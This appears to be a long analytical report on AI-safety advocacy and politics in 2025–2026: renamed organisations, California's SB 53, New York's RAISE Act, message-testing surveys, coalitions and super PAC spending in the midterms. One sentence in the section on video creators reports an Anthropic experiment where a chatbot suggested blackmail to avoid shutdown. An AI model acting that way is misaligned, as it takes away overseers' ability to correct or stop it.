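Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, apparently for reasons unrelated to the new political mood in Washington. It explained that "co" stood for collaboration with other donors and "efficient" for its interest in effectiveness, and that a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it. This explanation fits what the organisation was doing, since it had long spent mostly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and wanted to advise more donors. The new name may also have put some distance between it and the controversies over effective altruism, but it would be a guess to call that a motive.

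Its AI programme is a better example of changed language. Open Philanthropy used to call it "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and Coefficient Giving calls it "Navigating Transformative AI". The new title no longer names a danger, so it could appeal to donors who are mainly hopeful about AI.

Encode Justice was already calling itself Encode by December 2024, when it asked a federal court to let it support Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Vance's speech came later, so it did not prompt the name change. Dropping "Justice" may have made the group easier for Republicans to work with. But Encode had also shifted its work from algorithms in bail decisions to frontier models, and the old name no longer described much of it.

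### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, launched Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. The name combines "responsible", from "responsible AI", with "innovation" and doesn't mention safety. The group argues for safety rules on pro-innovation grounds.

The old American institute had made the same case in 2024, when it signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in a NIST release that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Carson's group used the same argument to recruit companies. In October 2024 the group and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised a letter asking Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute permanently in law. More than 60 organisations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.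 OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047 two months earlier. An institute that tested models by agreement would place little burden on them, and it might make state rules look unnecessary.

After the institute became CAISI, Carson's group praised the administration for understanding that innovation and security "must go hand in hand", and added that NIST's monitoring of frontier AI had begun under Trump's first presidency. This overstated Trump's role, since the institute was created under Biden, but it gave Republicans a reason to regard the work as theirs. The group also asked Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority, and lobbied for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

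In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same committee had approved a similar bill by Obernolte in September 2024, when Biden was president and the institute still had "safety" in its name. Obernolte had already avoided the word, proposing a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The 2026 bill shows that some Republicans would support testing if its name did not mention safety, but it does not show that the 2025 renaming won their support.

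### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have blocked any successor to SB 1047. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, rewrote the provision to tie it to federal broadband money.

Opposition to the moratorium was much broader than the safety movement. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Unions and musicians wanted to keep laws that protect workers and performers. The ethics group AI Now and the safety groups Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed the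 moratorium, so the two camps were at last making the same demand of the same legislators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" in *The New York Times*, while some of his competitors lobbied for it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, decided the matter. Her state had passed a law to stop AI from copying singers' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exceptions for children's safety and performers' likenesses. Critics said another clause would make the exceptions worthless because it barred state laws from placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

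The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. A few days earlier, a close vote had seemed possible.

Safety advocates helped to win, but their label contributed little to the victory. The governors talked about states' rights, Blackburn talked about children and country music, and hardly any senators needed a view on superintelligence to decide how to vote. The coalition agreed only on what it opposed. A Republican governor who wanted to protect her state's deepfake laws had not promised to support testing for frontier models.

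### SB 53: new words or weaker duties?

With the moratorium gone, Scott Wiener's second attempt in California, SB 53, could go ahead. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
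| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
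| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
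| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 mostly requires large companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they say they will, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether they had taken reasonable care.

Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and the Californian campaign against concentrated economic power, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third was a new group, the Secure AI Project, which replaced the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Nick Beckstead, one of its founders, had run the Future Fund before FTX collapsed, so anyone looking for the older identity that Leicht described behind the new label could have found it quickly. Unions and AI safety groups supported the bill again. Companies' positions changed the most. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. After Newsom signed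 SB 53, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI also responded warmly. Chamber of Progress opposed both bills.

The new wording is a weak explanation for the different result. Wiener had already presented SB 1047 as good for both safety and innovation, and Encode largely repeated that argument in 2025. The title of the bill that became law contains neither "safety" nor "innovation."

The legislature had not changed its position either. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and SB 53 by 29 to 8 on the final votes. Newsom changed his, but his stated objection to SB 1047 can't explain why, because SB 53 also regulates models based on their size. SB 53 adds a revenue test, which excludes small developers more firmly than SB 1047 did.

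But the duties had become much easier to meet. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. SB 53 largely made that promise a legal obligation. It dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, the provisions that companies had most reason to fear.

The expert working group Newsom set up after the veto also helped. It recommended transparency in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his bill to follow its report. A governor can more easily sign a bill that carries out his advisers' recommendations, whatever it costs companies. The moratorium's failure may also have mattered, since California could no longer expect Congress to settle the question. The record doesn't show how much each influence mattered, but the bill's weaker duties and the experts' approval each explain more than its vocabulary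 does.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, days after Lutnick removed "safety" from the federal institute's name, New York's legislature passed a bill that kept the word, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill, written by Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, passed 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly.

The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. In December she agreed to sign it if the legislature amended it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept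 a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which was stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers.

Hochul and the legislature bargained over the bill's duties and fines but left "Safety" in the title. About a week before she signed it, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The bill therefore became law while the federal government was hostile to the word "safety" and to state regulation of AI in general.

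## 2025 and 2026: campaigning on jobs, children and human control

Advocates won the state laws of 2025 mostly by bargaining with legislators and governors, and few voters noticed. Some safety groups concluded that without voters' support they would keep losing to companies with far more money. They looked for issues that might move people who had never worried about extinction, and identified jobs and children through market research.

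### The five-country survey

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit whose staff came to AI safety from marketing, surveyed about 10,000 people, roughly 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI came low on their list of problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. The foundation's press release about the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), predicted that a single scandal involving children, elections or relationships could turn this unease into a surge of public engagement. It also reported that women were 2.2 times more concerned about AI than men.

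*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws a strategy from these answers. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and optimists tended to be men and better off. The researchers infer that people who feel the system works against them see AI as part of that system. If so, advocates can connect AI to grievances people already have, without needing to persuade them that AI is a problem in itself.

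To find out whom to approach first, the foundation also asked respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements on each of fifteen subjects. It combined the answers that tended to go together and sorted people into 20 groups with similar attitudes. It then picked five that were worried about AI and more likely than average to take civic action. One, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", consists largely of white-collar workers who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. Another is older, affluent and socially progressive. The July press release calls this group "Globalist Guardians", and the November paper calls it "World Guardians". Neither explains the change, but "globalist" is a term of abuse on the American right.

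The survey can help a campaign decide where to advertise. It is weaker evidence for the press release's claim that the public is "ready to mobilize", because Seismic selected the five groups partly because they were already politically active, and people who already sign petitions will probably sign more, whether or not they concern AI.

### The test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025 the researchers tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, therefore, each person saw each message a little over three times:

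(15 × 4) / 18 ≈ 3.3

This method is called maximum difference scaling. The simplest version subtracts the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides the result by the number of times they saw it. A message seen 100 times, and chosen as best 20 times and as worst 40 times, would score −0.2.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People often rejected the messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last.

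The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices prevent polite respondents from calling every message compelling, as they could if they rated each one. But forced choices can only rank the messages. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is the same whether all 18 messages would move people to act or none would. The last-place finish of extinction warnings shows only that these respondents liked the other messages better, not that the warnings fail.

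Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One of the mental health messages, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until its user began to doubt what was real, did very badly, and without it the theme would have averaged zero. A different message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too, though probably not enough to put it first.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only a choice on a screen, which takes almost no effort. The focus groups suggest that people's choices can differ widely from what they would actually do. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore do little about the winning theme even if they feel strongly about it.

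Seismic has an interest in the result because it exists to run campaigns of the kind its paper recommends, and a third researcher works for Blue State, a campaign agency. But the researchers' own beliefs would incline them against the result. In a footnote, they count themselves among the people whom early warnings of "mortal danger" moved to act, and their paper reports that this message failed.

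A British experiment supports them on extinction but not on jobs. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a plan to divide people in each of two countries among eight conditions. The results from 3,467 British adults appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Seismic had not tested an environmental message. Over a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. However, that figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which harm led people to sign.

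Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on messages about AI. The third looks doubtful. In a YouGov survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. In the British experiment, concern for others helped motivate people to act, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People may respond to stories about jobs and children because they can picture a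 victim and someone to blame, even if they aren't the victim themselves.

### Did fear of losing control fall?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports that, in Seismic's survey, public concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite all the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, contradict this, writing that concern held steady at around 60%.

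| Source | Respondents | Subject of concern | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Various polls up to 2025 | Loss of control | About 60%, steady |
| *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | Attributed to Seismic's five-country survey | Loss of control | 67%, falling to 36% |
| YouGov | 1,110 US adults, November–December 2024 | AI ending the human race | 36% |
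| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | AI dominating humans | 69% |

The steady figure is much better supported. Seismic's researchers cite their own survey as one source for it. That survey ran only once, in June 2025, so it could not have measured a two-year fall without an earlier poll for comparison. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a similar level of concern a few weeks later, although 28 of its 69 percentage points come from people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

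The 36% may come from a different question, since YouGov got exactly that figure when it asked about the end of the human race. Comparing it with a 67% for loss of control would make concern appear to have collapsed, when the figures would only show that fewer people fear extinction than fear losing control. This explanation is unproven, but the same post also misreports the third of the psychological barriers, replacing it with the idea that stories need a hero and a victim, so an error in the numbers would not be surprising.

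The difference between the answers to the two questions matters more to advocates than the supposed trend. About two thirds of Americans say they are worried about machines dominating people, and roughly half as many say they are worried about extinction. A campaign for "human control" can therefore start with a much larger audience than a campaign against extinction, without changing the subject much.

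### An hour at Harvard

The evidence that extinction arguments can persuade people comes from a much friendlier setting. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and 13 on audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

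The median's jump from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. Respondents to the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up was enough to shift the median. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 didn't change theirs.

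The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, about 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording of the question also encouraged high answers, because people had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors.

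Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that the argument persuades open-minded people who hear it at length, though politeness towards the speaker would produce some of the same pattern.

The Harvard result doesn't contradict Seismic's, because the studies tested different things. Seismic asked strangers to compare single sentences, while the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an hour-long weekday evening event about the end of the world. The Harvard study didn't measure whether the audience did anything afterwards. Campaigns also can't count on an hour of attention, since most people will only ever hear a sentence of their message.

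### New signatories

On 22 October 2025, the day after Seismic finished its message test, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The preamble's list of dangers began with people becoming economically obsolete, continued with losses of freedom, dignity and control, and ended with extinction. Seismic would have recommended a similar order, but its test had ended too recently for the institute to have taken the order from it.

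The demand was tougher than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and it drew a different mix of signatories. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the sentence on extinction, did not sign this time. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

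The pro-human declaration of March 2026 went further by recruiting organisations as well as famous people. A conservative think tank signed alongside unions and churches. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing. The newspaper noted that these allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears, and the declaration did not require them to. Its headings, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", were broad enough to accommodate both a union concerned about layoffs and a church concerned about chatbots.

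Between 2023 and 2026, the safety movement lost the heads of the leading companies as co-signatories and gained populists, unions and churches. The new vocabulary probably made it easier for these new allies to sign. The movement's demands explain the loss of the company heads better, since no company building towards superintelligence could comfortably sign a call to ban it, whatever the call's title. It also helped that by 2026 more people had seen AI affect their work or their children, and the companies had become a bigger political target.

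Safety advocates formed fewer alliances with AI ethics researchers. The clearest example among the declaration's signatories is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness, inclusion and accountability. Its president in 2023, Marc Rotenberg, had already signed the pause letter, so the "pro-human" label did not win the organisation over. Even after it signed the declaration, its current president, Merve Hickok, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money pouring into rival AI camps had polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

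Refusals are harder to trace, because a signatory list does not show who declined or was never invited. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* and rejected the pause letter, had not softened her position by May 2025, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. The book treats predictions of doom and of paradise as two versions of the same hype. Someone who holds that view has little reason to sign a ban on superintelligence, since the ban presents as a serious possibility a machine that she considers mostly marketing.

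### Humans First and the video creators

A new group called Humans First took the idea of human control into street politics. Its name contains neither "AI" nor "safety", but *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter about protests against AI, announced it in the February and March issue as "a new AI-safety social movement". Alex McCoy, the group's Head of Left Coalition, talks more about billionaires and accountability than about superintelligence.

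In 2025 and 2026, other groups sought an audience by funding professional video creators, after a decade in which the movement's donors had concentrated on elite institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects through a "digital media accelerator" and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output during that time deal with AI's effects on society. One of them had previously reviewed novels on TikTok, and others came from climate activism.

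All the videos that ControlAI, a British group, had on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views between them. A single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. The creator's existing following must account for most of the difference, and view counts don't show how many people went on to call Congress. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

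The videos don't all follow Seismic's advice. One of ControlAI's collaborations promised a 17-second trick that could stop AI from killing the viewer. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. One video with two titles at different times is not a controlled test. The view count may also reflect something Seismic didn't measure, since a title about death could attract clicks without making people want to sign a petition.

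Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who appeared in one of Sanders's videos, told the fellows that technical terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to strangers. He had better luck in bars and taxis with "I think we might all die". Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born fellow whose audience is about 70% female, mostly posts about work. Each may have chosen the right message for their own audience.

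### Should there be a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, the policy writer who had doubted that the "security" label would rescue the movement, objected to this direction in September 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes him as fearing that simplistic slogans would dominate a popular movement and push it towards misguided proposals, and that careful organisations would suffer from their association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

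By 2026 he worried more specifically that a movement trying to answer everyone's complaint about AI would fill up with demands that draw a crowd, such as a halt to building data centres, and that legislators choosing which demands to keep might drop those about existential risk. He thought the safety community's best assets were its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, similarly doubted that safety researchers and opponents of data centres could agree even on how much water a data centre uses.

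McCoy called this attitude "anti-politics". In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argued that Congress would pass some AI legislation whether or not safety advocates took part, and that the organised groups that did take part would decide what went into it. He thought a persuasive argument couldn't match the industry's money unless voters adopted it. Voters would protest about jobs, surveillance and children, he argued, but he called these issues symptoms and described the disease as a small number of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He thought this lack of accountability was also how superintelligence might get built.

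John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to the public, agreed with the goal but wanted to take "side roads" to reach it. Extinction remained his main concern. He thought advocates should run "full speed ahead" towards parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres, because campaigning directly on extinction had left them stuck.

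The size of the protests supports his view. In March 2026 a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. One placard read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke for people who had followed OpenAI's boardroom disputes. PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, had about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that around the same time a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair to the protests, because a town council can reject a building, while nobody at a London march has the power to block superintelligence.

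As a compromise, PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its demand for a pause. This addresses Leicht's fear, because recruits can't replace the central demand with one of their own. It also limits who will join. One reader on the effective altruism forum, who thought extinction risk was massively overblown, wrote that they would never join a movement devoted to it but would join one that dealt with harms already visible. PauseAI has had little money, under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, so its small crowds are not a fair test of this approach.

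Politicians do seem to want public support before they act. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament told its Brussels conference she agreed with the group but needed more public support before she could act. PauseAI has an interest in telling this story because it raises money to build public support, but most people who have lobbied a politician would find it believable.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a law against a familiar harm will also help against an unfamiliar one. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can, because public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. All of these would also be useful against catastrophic risks. They concede that the anger might lead only to age limits and parental controls, and that campaigners would have to push deliberately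 for more.

In 2025, California's legislature passed both SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, the frontier bill. The child safety bill did not crowd out the frontier bill, which is some evidence against Leicht's fear. But SB 243 does not require anyone to test for catastrophic risks, and without SB 53 it would have done very little for the safety movement's original concern. McCoy is probably right that advocates need allies with votes. Leicht's warning still applies to whoever drafts the demands, because allies who joined over chatbots have no obvious reason to insist on audits of frontier models.

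Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thought the climate movement had coped with the same problem because its factions, from shareholders to people who block roads, shared the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure whether the people worried about AI could agree on a single goal. "Human control" is the nearest candidate so far, but it is vague enough that a screenwriter and a superintelligence researcher can both support it while wanting different laws.

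### "Doomer"

While advocates were choosing names with some care, super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump were already calling the safety community "doomers" and accusing it of holding back American progress. The word is effective because it describes a temperament, which makes it easier to dismiss a proposal, such as outside audits, as gloom instead of assessing it.

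David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A few rich donors did pay for much of the movement's work, and by 2026 for some of its videos, but his explanation of public opinion does not fit the evidence well. If extinction warnings had turned people against AI, extinction should rank high among their worries, but Seismic found that it ranked last. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Some of the public's concern was economic. In a survey of more than 1,400 Californians that Futurism reported, 59% believed AI would most likely benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

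Opinion of AI is also negative well outside the reach of American donors. The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026), working with Seismic, found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries of the 2025 survey, above all on disinformation and unemployment. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

Opponents also said that the regulation "doomers" wanted would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included the donors Moskovitz and Tallinn. Some people inside the movement partly agreed. Daniel Kokotajlo denied that advocates raised the alarm in order to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many were too close to them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch complained that some advocates still divided the companies into good guys and bad guys. A campaign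 that joins unions in attacking AI companies in general is harder to dismiss as a front for one of them.

### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within two days police arrested two other people, apparently unconnected to him, over shots fired at the same house.

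PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". On Reddit and Instagram, people with no visible link to AI safety joked about the attack and asked where they could contribute to bail. Transformer saw this as a sign of anger at billionaires that nobody had channelled into politics, and argued that an organised movement would give such people something better to do. It also pointed out that decades of frightening climate warnings had not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

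Little evidence supports either Lehane's explanation or that reply. One suspect's reading habits can't establish what drove him, and the climate movement differs from this one in too many ways to serve as a control. But advocates had worried about their public language before April. The Center for AI Safety had hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the phrase and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down.

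Leicht had predicted that a popular movement would make careful groups answer for the movement's fringe. The attack supported this prediction, because PauseAI had to explain 34 messages on its server even though it forbids its members to do anything illegal.

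## 2026: safety money in the US midterm elections

While PauseAI was drawing about 300 people to its largest march, wealthier people with similar worries were paying for election advertisements. Super PACs focused mainly on AI spent more than $70 million on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, and those that wanted stricter rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Within two days, Kleinman (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, presented the result as a victory for his side in *The pro-human movement is winning*.

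### The groups and their names

The industry moved first, in August 2025, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new $100 million network called Leading the Future. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI (Fortune, 2025). It wanted light regulation under a single federal law that would override state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

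Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Its leader, Brad Carson, had already built Americans for Responsible Innovation around the argument that safety rules help innovation. Two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls these two groups "AI Populists" because they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

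| Network | Committees | Main known funders | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans), Building the Future (for data centres) | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans), Public First PAC | Anthropic, through a non-profit; Dario Amodei; Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
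| Guardrails Alliance | A super PAC and a non-profit | AI company employees, unions of teachers and professors | Make AI industry money toxic for candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | A super PAC | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

None of these committees has "AI" or "safety" in its name. Public First went furthest in fitting names to audiences, using "Jobs and Democracy" for one party's voters and "Defending Our Values" for the other's. "Guardrails" comes closest to describing a policy, but both sides use the word. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said his group would back candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

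Journalists settled on "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" as short names for the two sides. Leading the Future was happy with the first, and its spokesman promised "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). "Pro-safety" covered both Carson's network and the populists, so "safety" again had a broad meaning in the campaign finance tables, which this time included teachers' unions.

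### What the advertisements talked about

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a report for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm praised Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. In Texas they backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with ads that did not mention AI.

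A super PAC that wants a particular person in Congress will use whatever message seems likely to win, so the omission is not surprising. But it makes a victory weaker evidence of public support for AI safety, since a Texan who voted for a candidate because of his views on Trump did not endorse AI safety, even if safety advocates paid for the ad.

Leading the Future did argue about AI policy in New York, where it tried to defeat Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act. An early ad said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). In Kansas, a pro-AI conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

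The parties themselves were more willing to talk about AI. American party committees publish "redbox" pages with the messages they would like super PACs to use, since the two may not coordinate privately. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the House Democrats' pages mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the battleground races. A typical line attacked a Republican for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found that Democrats ran anti-technology or anti-data-centre ads in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

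Most candidates preferred to talk about electricity bills, but extinction also came up. One campaign ad in Montana showed Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed banning superintelligent AI and systems that improve themselves, and called the issue "the existential crisis of our time", Hashim and Irwin reported. Extinction had come last in Seismic's message test a year earlier, but El-Sayed won, which at least shows that a candidate can use the theme and win in a good year for his party.

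### Counting the money

By 6 November, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates, by Gage's count. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, or 61% of the total. Most of that $44.4 million probably came from Public First and its allies. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Hashim and Irwin reported that Tomorrow Together had announced spending of $4 million.

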